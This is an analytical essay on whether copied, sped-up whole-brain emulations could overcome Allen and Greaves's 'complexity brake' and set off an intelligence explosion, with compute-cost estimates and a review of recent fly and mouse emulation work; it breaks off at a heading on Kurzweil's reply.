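# The complexity brake: could emulated minds working in parallel discover how intelligence works and set off an intelligence explosion?

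## Emulated minds and the argument for an intelligence explosion

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, would copy a brain into software. The technology is hypothetical, and nobody has emulated a human brain. A scanner would record the structure of a particular brain in fine detail, and a computer would use the recording to run a model accurate enough to behave as that brain would.

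Emulated minds matter to an old argument about how machines might come to exceed human intelligence. If a computer can run one working human mind, then many computers can run many copies of it, and perhaps run them fast. These copies might work out how intelligence arises, which human scientists have not done, and use the answer to build better minds that would continue the work. An obvious objection is the complexity brake. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves coined the term in 2011 for the claim that understanding a natural system more deeply requires ever more specialised knowledge, which slows progress.

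### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is the standard account, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports that its organisers knew of no comprehensive evaluation since.

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by reproducing the behaviour of its processor and memory. Sandberg and Bostrom use it only for a one-to-one model, in which every relevant property of the original has a counterpart, whereas a simulation includes only some of those properties. In their formal definition, a system has a state x(t) that changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is its input, and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates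 the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A program that imitated someone's conversation perfectly but followed a different rule from the person's brain would therefore be a simulation.

No model could match a brain exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny errors then grow without limit. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

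Most models in computational neuroscience are simulations in this sense. They use simplified neurons and learning rules, and often only a sample of the cells. Artificial neural networks belong to the same category, and AI systems built on them acquire their abilities by training on data, not by copying an individual's brain. An emulation would begin with the skills, memories and limits of the person scanned.

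The roadmap ranks levels of success, from an inventory of the brain's parts up to an emulation that is the same person as the original. A research workforce needs something in between. An emulation that kept a trained scientist's memories and could do that scientist's job could start work at once, while one with only generic human behaviour and learning capacity would need an education first. *Replication Ethics* (2017) questions whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Neither doubt affects the argument here, since a workforce that behaved exactly like scientists would produce the same results either way.

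### Copying without understanding

The roadmap's central hypothesis is that emulating a brain would require little understanding of it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. On their account, emulation mostly needs the first kind of knowledge, in the form of a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Applying the rules to the database would reproduce the behaviour of the whole brain, whether or not anyone could explain it. Their example is the theory that synchronised oscillations bind separate features into one concept. If the theory is right, and the oscillations arise from properties of neurons and their connections, a model that reproduces those properties correctly will also oscillate correctly, even if its builders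 have never heard of the theory.

They accept that emulation would need some understanding of the brain. Somebody has to judge which data are relevant and know enough about higher-level behaviour to test whether the model works. How much understanding is needed depends on the scale of the model. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from abstract computational modules down to quantum interactions. Near the top, a modeller must understand what whole regions of the brain compute. Near the bottom, the modeller can rely on well-understood physics, but the model may need more computing power than anyone can supply. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants favoured levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons, through the electrical properties of cell membranes, to the concentrations of chemicals inside small compartments of cells. They thought that scanning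 at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres would supply the data.

Emulating the brain at a middle level of detail works only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that its larger-scale behavior can be predicted without simulating the smaller scales. One can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following each atom, because the light and the atoms change on very different scales. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so one must simulate the small eddies to predict the large ones. If the brain has scale separation at some level, a model at that level is enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

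Critics question whether we know enough about the brain's parts to emulate it. *Replication Ethics* notes that nobody knows whether a description in terms of neurons and synapses is sufficient to explain how the brain functions. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), a step-by-step summary of Allen's 2011 essay, includes his objection that even with good scans, completing the model takes a good understanding of how the parts behave, and that neuroscience has little. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, though itself pessimistic, quotes the optimists' answer. They argue that brain cells are small and run on ordinary chemistry, so science should eventually understand their signalling, and that since a brain's signal processing is the sum of its cells', whoever can emulate the cells can emulate the brain.

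In the critics' favor, the premise seems plausible to me only in a narrow form: copying a brain would take no theory of intelligence, but it would take a great deal of cell biology and a very large amount of data. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping the wiring of a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to check the automated tracing. A wiring map is not enough for a working model, which also requires knowledge of how the parts behave. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the problem into scanning and "functionalization", and this knowledge belongs to functionalization.

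### Intelligence explosions and speed explosions

An emulation of an able scientist is only as able as the scientist. The idea of a much more able machine comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

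In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned this into an explicit argument. First comes AI of human level, then AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and then AI++, as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on repetition. If each system can build a successor that exceeds it by some fixed margin, a long enough series will reach superintelligence.

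Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which minds get faster without getting more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave a short argument for a speed explosion in 1996. He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling then takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed goes to infinity within four years. Either explosion could happen without the other, but they could also happen together. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, then after n generations the minds are 2ⁿ times as fast and 1.1ⁿ times as intelligent, and both figures grow without limit within the same four years. Physical law rules out the infinities, but Chalmers thinks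 human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so a large increase could still be possible.

In a footnote he adds the "population explosion", a rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers, which Ray Solomonoff had discussed in 1985. With emulation, this is the most direct route to more research, because a copied scientist needs no training.

Writers have used "singularity" for several of these ideas. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it with a 2005 book. In its strictest sense, it means the point where speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers uses it for Good's explosion itself. It is more convenient to use the term loosely, for the abrupt, unpredictable change in civilisation that an intelligence explosion would cause, because this separates the explosion from its effect.

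### The argument in five steps

Emulation does not lead to an explosion in any obvious way. Chalmers calls a method of making minds "extendible" if one can easily improve it to get more intelligent minds, and he doubts that emulation qualifies. Biological reproduction has the same defect. Past a certain point, a better copy of a brain is only a better copy. He does see ways round this. Emulations on fast hardware or in large clusters might create AI+ sooner than people could, engineers might modify emulated brains, and work with simulated brains might reveal how cognition operates. Put the workforce and the understanding together and the argument runs as follows:

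1. Scanners and computers can copy a human brain into software before anyone understands how it produces intelligence.
2. Copying and faster hardware turn a few emulated scientists into a very large research workforce.
3. That workforce finds a theory of cognition, meaning an explanation of how a mind produces intelligent behaviour that is good enough to design a better mind from it.
4. With the theory, the researchers build minds more intelligent than their own.
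5. Those minds find further improvements, and the gains compound.

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presents joint work with Carl Shulman, comes close to giving the whole chain of argument. She says that if hardware has been accumulating for years while the software problem stayed unsolved, the first digital mind could be copied billions of times very quickly. With a thousandfold speed-up, a developer with a four-year lead over its rivals would have four thousand years of working time. And if human researchers can design artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full breadth of human abilities), then simulated humans can design it faster. She also explains why emulations could not easily improve their own minds. The brain looks to her like "spaghetti code", a tangled program that wasn't built to be improved one part at a time.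 Trial and error might still work on it, but deliberate redesign needs something like step 3.

Salamon's inference is sound as far as it goes, but it is conditional, and the complexity brake casts doubt on the condition. The brake hardly affects step 2, which depends mostly on computing capacity, and it affects step 1 only insofar as that step depends on the biology of the brain's parts. Step 4 is nearly true by definition, since an explanation that didn't help in designing a better mind would not count as a theory of cognition. The doubt therefore mainly concerns step 3. A theory of cognition is deep knowledge of a natural system, which Allen and Greaves expect to become harder to extend, and the first two steps provide researchers but none of this knowledge.

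The roadmap partly supports each side. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience. An experimenter could pause an emulated brain, inspect any part of it and run the same moment again. Yet they think it entirely possible to know all the brain's components and interactions without gaining any insight into how these produce intelligence. That possibility makes step 1 attractive, but it also means that step 3 is not guaranteed. A proponent needs some further reason to think that more researchers, working faster, would find the theory, while a defender of the brake has to show that the difficulty would outgrow the workforce.

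The brake applies again at step 5, because each improved mind has to find another improvement after its predecessors have taken the easier ones. Chalmers's argument depends here on his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as his most crucial assumption and describes how it might fail. A 10% gain might lead to only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains would compound to about 21% at most, however many generations followed, whereas a steady 10% would produce a hundredfold increase in forty-nine generations. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions of this kind, which its defenders have not adequately supported.

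### Who set emulation against the brake

The five-step argument against the complexity brake does not appear to have a single author. Its parts are older than the term "complexity brake". Sandberg and Bostrom cite work by the economist Robin Hanson from 1994 and 2008 on the economic effects of copyable brains. A collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues includes Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" and Shulman's "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", whose titles both use slang for a sudden intelligence explosion. Chalmers published a year before Allen and Greaves, and Salamon's talk does not mention Allen and Greaves.

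In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) judged that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, while slower processors kept its impact gradual. More tentatively, they suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscience fully understands them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. Their abstract does not discuss the complexity brake.

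Cannon (2011) has the best claim to being the first to connect emulation with the complexity brake, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, a blog post dated 13 October 2011 and updated in January 2026. Hanson may have been as early. According to a comment under *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, he found faults in Allen's reasoning at the time. Cannon argues that the singularity does not require understanding, because people can scan and model systems they do not understand. Allen had said that scans would have to capture the brain's function as well as its structure. Cannon agreed, and pointed to advances in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). These are weak support, because fMRI tracks blood flow through regions containing very many neurons, which is far coarser than the nanometre scale that the Oxford workshop had in mind.

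Even with better scanning, Cannon's reply answers the complexity brake only at step 1. His approach would produce software that thinks as well as a person, but one emulated person is no closer to a theory of cognition than the original was. He does not mention copies working in parallel. An answer at step 3 has to start with those copies and how many of them the available computers could run.

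## How many emulated researchers there could be, and how fast they would think

A school-leaver needs about a decade of study to become an independent scientist. The owner of an emulated scientist could make another by copying a file of a few million gigabytes. Step 2 of the argument relies on this difference to turn a few emulations into a research workforce. The size of that workforce depends on how much computing power one emulation uses, and on how much the world has when emulation first works.

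### Ways to multiply a scientist

Sandberg and Bostrom thought copyable brains could have an immense economic impact. One reason is that a project could scan the best few people in each specialty and run hundreds of copies of each. It could also have one emulation take a course and then copy that emulation, so that every new copy had the training. However, a thousand copies of one person would share that person's habits and blind spots, so they would bring less variety than a thousand different people.

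A fast enough computer would also let an emulation think faster than the original. Five copies at normal speed and one copy at five times normal speed would both do five years of thinking in a calendar year. Only the fast copy could spend all five years on a single chain of reasoning, in which each step builds on the last.

Software does not fall ill or retire, but a faithful emulation would still get tired, because it would reproduce the cells and chemistry that make a brain need sleep. If it slept eight hours a night and worked the rest of the time, it would work about 5,800 hours a year, against roughly 2,000 for a person with a full-time job. The operators could avoid losing hours to sleep by saving a copy of an emulated scientist who is rested and familiar with the problem, running it for a shift, and then starting the saved copy again. These shifts would fill all 8,760 hours of the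 year, and at five times normal speed they would give one emulation the working hours of about 22 people.

The drawback is that each fresh copy would know nothing of the previous shift beyond what its predecessor wrote down. The method therefore suits short, self-contained jobs, such as checking a proof, better than research that requires years of accumulated experience.

### A project that copies its own engineers

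Carl Shulman combined several of these advantages in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), a response to Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom". Hanson had imagined competing projects that cut the cost of running an emulation. He expected the first several orders of magnitude to come easily and further savings to be hard to find. Once an emulation cost less than the wages of some profession, a project would start selling the emulation's labour.

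Shulman pointed out that the project could employ this labour itself. At that stage, an emulated copy of one of its own engineers costs less than an outside recruit and already knows the design. The copy can also study an unfamiliar field at high speed before the project makes more copies of it. Progress is then limited by how much hardware the project can get rather than by a shortage of expert staff.

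He described the feedback with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the emulation software. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing equipment the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as knowledge accumulates. The stock of knowledge therefore grows at the rate

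ds/dt = h · e(s)

Shulman treats h as fixed in the short run, so the outcome depends on how strongly efficiency responds to knowledge. Suppose the first doubling of knowledge takes one year. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, every later doubling also takes a year. If efficiency rises only with the square root of knowledge, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If it rises with the square of knowledge, each doubling takes half as long, and since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, knowledge becomes infinite after two years.

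Shulman claims that a tenfold increase in h, above the level that gives steady growth, would produce "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". His equation supports a weaker claim. Because h multiplies the whole right-hand side, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast but doesn't change the shape of the curve. In the square-root case, the first doubling would take five weeks instead of a year, but the doublings would still get longer. A few decades of slowing progress compressed into a few years might look like an explosion to outsiders, but a fixed stock of hardware, however large, cannot turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. In the equation, ten people working for one year also achieve as much as one person working for ten, so it leaves out diminishing returns to added researchers.

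A simpler part of the argument does not depend on the equation. By the time emulated engineers are cheaper than human ones, a few thousand people of varying ability will have made substantial progress on the software. A workforce many times larger and more capable on average should be able to make more. The present field is smaller than the one Shulman had in mind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the aims of brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included.

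Shulman expected a government that backed such a project to give it a large share of the nation's server farms, enough to run "many millions of copies" at normal human speed. A private project would risk nationalisation, but it might pay for hardware by having fast emulations produce games, books and music to sell online, or borrow server time from a few billionaires and chief executives. Whether anyone could run many millions of copies depends on how much computing power each one needs.

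### Computing power per brain

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at each level of detail from the number of brain parts a model would have to track and the arithmetic needed to update them. For the electrical behaviour of cells, they assumed 10¹⁵ small compartments, each needing about a thousand operations per update and ten thousand updates a second, or 10²² operations per second in total. They then projected when a machine of that power would cost $1 million. In each range below, the earlier year follows the trend for supercomputers and the later year the slower trend for ordinary computers.

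| Level of detail | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5. Electrical behaviour of cell compartments | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6. Chemical concentrations | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 7. Proteins | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| 10. Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

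A billion-dollar project could reach each level 11 to 19 years sooner. All the dates assume that the trends of 2008 continue. The choice of level matters far more than the budget, because the computing requirement rises ten-million-fold from level four to level six, the range that most participants in the Oxford workshop favoured.

A newer estimate, from a 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the transition to advanced AI, is that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The memo's author offers these as rough estimates, and Claude, an AI model, produced most of the appendices that derive them. The author posts as djbinder and is almost certainly Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, since the career on that profile matches the biography in AI Frontiers' *Damon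 Binder*.

The derivation begins with one of the reference models from Zanichelli and colleagues. It has 86 billion neurons, each divided into five compartments, and 170 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), and it updates everything ten thousand times a second. Running it takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, the capacity of about 200,000 H100 chips. In practice it would take perhaps 400,000 to a million, because the chips could not fetch the data for every synapse fast enough.

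Most of this work would be wasted, however, because cortical neurons fire only a few times a second and more than 99.9% of the synapse updates would have no signal to process. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it would run perhaps 10 to 50 times faster overall, and less precise arithmetic would make it twice as fast again. After that, memory would be the limit, since the machine must hold 1 to 3.5 million gigabytes of synapse data and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Binder calculates the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

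The lower chip counts assume that the model can leave out many of the faintest synapses, which nobody has validated for a detailed brain model. Nobody has published a test of how well tens of thousands of chips would pass sparse signals to one another, either. How much detail the emulation needs is a larger uncertainty than either of these. The roadmap's level four would need about 15,000 H100s, close to Binder's range, but its level five would need about 150 million. Like level five, the model behind Binder's figures represents the electrical behaviour of cells, but it uses five compartments per neuron, while the roadmap allowed more than ten thousand.

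Binder thinks emulations could run at up to about five times real time. The speed is limited because the model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time, and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. With 20,000 chips, each simulates 4.3 million neurons, which takes about 11 microseconds per step. At five times real time, the chips have 20 microseconds for each step, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times, they have only 10 microseconds, which is too little to finish the step.

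The thousandfold speed-up in Salamon's talk would leave a tenth of a microsecond for each step. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so a machine that synchronised all its parts at every step would have to be much smaller than a data centre. Such a speed-up therefore requires a different kind of computer rather than more of today's chips.

### From chips to researchers

On Binder's figures, a million H100s would run between 25 and 100 emulations, so a million emulations would need between 10 and 40 billion H100s. According to the forecast Binder uses, the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s for AI at the end of 2026, which is enough for 1,000 to 4,000 emulations if nobody used the chips for anything else.

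Even 25 to 100 emulations would be useful. Running continuously at five times normal speed, they would work as many hours as roughly 550 to 2,200 full-time researchers, more than the number of people who now work directly on emulation. But renting a million chips would cost $2 million an hour, or about $17.5 billion a year. Binder finds that an hour of emulated work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's work at $200.

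A thousandfold gain in efficiency, at the same price per chip, would change this:

| | Binder's estimate | After a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per emulation | 10,000–40,000 | 10–40 |
| Emulations on a million chips | 25–100 | 25,000–100,000 |
| Chips for a million emulations | 10–40 billion | 10–40 million |
| Cost per hour of running time | $20,000–80,000 | $20–80 |

Emulated scientists would then be cheaper than human ones, which is where Shulman's argument begins. His "many millions of copies" would still be hard to reach. Suppose an hour of emulated work costs $200, the same as the professional's hour. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for 100 chips per emulation, so the world's 40 million chips could support 400,000 emulations. One country's share would support fewer. Millions of copies would require either emulations that cost far less than a human wage or much more hardware.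 The billions of copies Salamon mentioned would need at least 10 billion chips, even after the thousandfold gain.

The gain is possible but uncertain. Binder cites an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that a computer might match the brain's cognitive work with 10¹⁵ operations per second, hundreds of times fewer than a detailed model uses. Engineers might get closer to that figure by training a simpler neural network to imitate the emulation. Binder thinks such a network could reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but is much less confident that it could reproduce how a person's thoughts and memories develop over years. But because memory determines the number of chips, a program that did a thousandth of the calculations and still stored every synapse would need almost as many chips as before.

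### Hardware overhang

Cheaper and better hardware could provide the same gain if emulation arrives late enough. Sandberg and Bostrom found that processing power per dollar had been rising tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, and memory per dollar tenfold every 4.8 years. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement takes 11 to 19 years. The number of emulations on the first day therefore depends on which of the necessary technologies arrives last.

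Anders Sandberg explained why in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), an account of a talk he gave with Shulman about AI in general. If computing power holds AI back, the first system of human ability will appear as soon as the richest project can afford to run it. There will be little hardware left for copies, and growth will have to wait for new chips. If missing ideas hold AI back instead, hardware will accumulate while researchers look for them, as in Salamon's argument, and the first system can run as many copies at once or as a few very fast ones. This accumulated hardware is called a hardware overhang.

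The same reasoning applies to emulation, with scanning and neuroscience taking the place of ideas about software. If computing is the last to be ready, the first emulation may need an entire data centre, and the project may be able to run only one. If neuroscience is last, and is ready 15 years after a machine that can run one emulation became affordable, the same money would buy enough memory for about a thousand, assuming memory gets cheaper at the roadmap's rate. If scanning is last, there could also be many emulations, but they might be copies of very few people.

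The harder neuroscience is, the longer emulation takes, and the more hardware there is when it arrives. The difficulty behind the complexity brake therefore also tends to produce a larger first workforce of emulated researchers. But they would be studying the same brain, and the difficulty that delayed emulation might also delay a theory of cognition. A defender of the five-step argument cannot simply assume both that the hardware overhang will be large and that cognition will be easy to understand.

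### Sandberg's model of what arrives last

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate the probability of each order in which computing, scanning and neuroscience could become ready for emulation. A Monte Carlo model draws values for its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts how often each result occurs. In this one, emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready.

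For each scenario, the model randomly picks a level of detail for the emulation, centred on the electrical behaviour of cells and typically varying by about one level. It also picks a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Future computing power follows an S-shaped curve fitted to past data, because physical limits must eventually slow its growth. Serious work on scanning begins within 30 years and then takes about a decade, give or take another decade. The time neuroscience needs to turn scans into working models varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg considered this the hardest input to estimate, and he assumed that the problem can be solved.

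In 100,000 scenarios, the median date for the first emulation was 2064. Half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4% fell before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of scenarios in which computers never became powerful enough. Computing was the last of the required technologies to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg also estimated how many emulations $1 million could run when emulation first succeeded. If computing power was the last requirement to be met, $1 million would run between a thousandth of an emulation and one, because the model lets a project spend up to $1 billion to run its first. If scanning or neuroscience came last, the most typical results were below a thousand emulations, but the upper quarter reached several billion and the upper tenth reached 10¹⁶. These extremes occur when the brain turns out to be simple to model and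 the breakthrough comes after computing has been getting cheaper for decades. Sandberg was unsure how much weight they deserve.

The model shows how the possible workforces can differ by many powers of ten, but it gives little guidance on which to expect. Sandberg called it in many ways just a combination of his own guesses. Its most relevant output, which technology arrives last, also depends on the data used. When he used economist William Nordhaus's older series of computing prices, neuroscience arrived last in 51% of the successful cases and computing in only 32%. The median date moved only from 2064 to 2059, but the share of scenarios in which computers never became powerful enough rose to 51%. The model also ignores the cost of energy, although in some scenarios a single emulation would use more electricity than the world produced in 2010.

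### Emulation in late 2026

Brain emulation has progressed furthest in very small animals. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, counts eleven organisms whose brain wiring scientists had mapped completely: nine worms and two fruit flies. He judges that no existing model is fully biologically accurate. The table combines his figures with newer work on the fly.

| Animal | Neurons | Complete wiring map | Share of neurons recorded in a living animal | Models so far |
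|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Yes | About 50% | Whole nervous system with a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | Up to 166,000 | Yes | About 1% | Whole brain with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | No | About 2% | Part of the visual cortex, 52,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | No | About 0% | Test of a basic model at 1/120 of real time |

The worm shows how much a wiring map leaves out. Scientists have had a map of its neurons since 1986, yet Schons describes the behaviour of the best digital worms as limited and often inaccurate. Modellers also need recordings of living neurons to learn how cells process signals, and these are scarce for larger animals. For mice, he thinks robust recording of the whole brain may not come until late this century, if at all.

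Most of the recent news about brain emulation concerns flies. In 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body and obtained several kinds of behaviour. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. The original scan covered only the brain, so nobody could trace the real motor neurons. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, Eon instead connected the brain's signals to ready-made patterns of movement. The simulated fly cannot form long-term memories.

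A newer map, released by Google and the Janelia Research Campus, fills part of that gap. It covers a male fly's entire central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections (Leong 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). Within days, programmers had used it to play video games such as *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* player was overtrained on a single track, makes little use of visual input and cannot play other tracks.

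Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years of its announcement. That looks very optimistic, since nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse brain or has imaged a piece of rodent brain larger than about one cubic millimetre. In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons argues that better microscopy, coloured protein labels and automated tracing now make a full map possible in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. This is far below the Wellcome Trust's estimate. In his guide, Schons puts the current cost for mice at more than $1,000 per neuron, so the new methods would have to cut it about 700-fold.

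Researchers have run a basic brain model at human scale on about 14,000 graphics chips, 120 times slower than real time. The links between the chips limited its speed. The run tested whether computers could handle a network of that size, and did not copy anyone's brain. Binder quotes an estimate by Schons of about $1 billion for a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. Schons adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. Binder expects general AI well before then. He also calculates that the chips for one emulation could run more than a thousand copies of a current AI model, so he doubts anyone would choose emulations for ordinary research.

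If emulations are to work as scientists, the most serious gap in current brain models is learning. Most of these models keep the strength of every connection fixed. Binder thinks a human emulation of this kind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. Without them, an emulated scientist could not follow up the previous day's result, however many copies the computers could run.

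To fix this, neuroscientists would have to find the rules by which connections change over hours and days. They cannot watch this happen in detail across a brain, because the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue and so capture it only once. They could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known ways and examine them at different times afterwards. Binder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature, and spending more would not speed this up.

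## The complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil expected the singularity in about 2045. Allen and Greaves (2011) disagreed in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review* that October. They thought a singularity might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming", mainly because of the complexity brake. They described the brake as slowing the study of cognition rather than stopping it, which leaves open whether a large enough workforce could make up for the lost speed.

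### What Allen and Greaves claimed

Kurzweil based his date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he expected the 21st century to bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when he was writing. Allen and Greaves replied that past trends are not physical laws and can end at any time.

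Their larger complaint was that running existing software on faster machines would not bring about a singularity. Somebody would have to write more intelligent software, they argued, and that would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to acquire. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long extracts from both sides, including this argument.

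Allen and Greaves expected this understanding to come slowly because of the complexity brake. They wrote that scientists need more specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories. Their main example was the brain. The closer researchers look, the more variation they find among neurons, so the brain's structure gets harder to understand. According to AI Impacts' outline, the essay also applied the brake to AI research, so designing a mind from scratch would not avoid it.

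This account confuses the size of a problem with the effort needed to make progress on it. An explorer who learns that an island is really a continent has much more land to map, but may still map each mile as quickly as before. Progress slows only if each advance takes more effort than the last, and the discovery of more variation among neurons is mainly evidence about the problem's size. The physicist Claudius Gros gives a better example of rising effort. In *Emotional control* (2011), he points out that life expectancy has grown linearly for two centuries, although medical research has expanded very rapidly. Allen and Greaves offered no such measurement for the study of cognition. As AI Impacts objects, purely qualitative claims that progress is slow and has far to go cannot show that it will miss a particular date.

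Allen and Greaves also held that evolution had refined each of the brain's structures and circuits individually, whereas the transistors in a memory chip are identical. A researcher who understood one circuit would have to start again with the next. They also thought progress in neuroscience depends on flashes of insight, which nobody can schedule and which sometimes overturn accepted ideas. Their examples included the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after repeated use.

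Their last argument concerned brain maps. In their analogy, recounted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the modeller would also have to know how the parts work together. Such doubts are older than the essay. *The Brain* (1998) describes sceptics who compared brain mapping to charting a city's communication networks, matching the traffic to social events, and then claiming to have explained the city's culture.

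### The same claims with emulated scientists

The argument about maps is an objection to step 1, copying a brain. If emulation succeeds, neuroscientists must already know enough about how the brain's parts function, so the objection no longer applies to that step.

A related problem affects step 3, the search for a theory of cognition. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asks what methods would extract a conceptual understanding of the brain even from unlimited measurements, and says that the field has no clear answer. It is also unclear what such an understanding would consist of. Emulation would supply the measurements but would not answer either question.

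The point about hardware and software also applies, though only at a later stage. An emulated scientist's software comes from the scan, so nobody has to write it, but somebody still has to improve it to make the scientist more intelligent.

Emulation helps most with the problem of specialisation. As a science divides into more fields, fewer people work in each and fewer still know any two of them. Ten fields make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A human who spent a decade mastering each of two fields would finish well into middle age. An emulation running at five times normal speed, Binder's rough upper limit, would finish in four calendar years, and the project could then copy it. A large workforce of emulations could therefore cover combinations of knowledge that no human scientist has. This relieves a shortage of experts, but it does not make the brain any simpler. If understanding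 the brain keeps requiring new fields, the project has to keep adding workers, and they have to spend more of their time explaining their results to one another.

The claim that evolution shaped each brain structure individually is equally true or false whoever does the research. But the kind of complexity it describes suits a large workforce. If a thousand circuits each need a separate explanation, a thousand teams can look for the explanations at the same time. A small field that studied the circuits one by one would take a thousand times as long. A large workforce loses this advantage if nobody can understand a circuit apart from the others.

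Copying also helps less with insight than one might expect from the number of workers. If only one scientist in a hundred could have a particular idea, a thousand different scientists would almost certainly include someone who could. But if the thousand were all copies of one scientist chosen at random, there would be a 99% chance that none of them could have it, at least until different work and experiences made the copies think differently. A project that depended on rare insights would benefit from scanning many people, including some whom others in their field consider eccentric.

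### Kurzweil's case for a simpler brain

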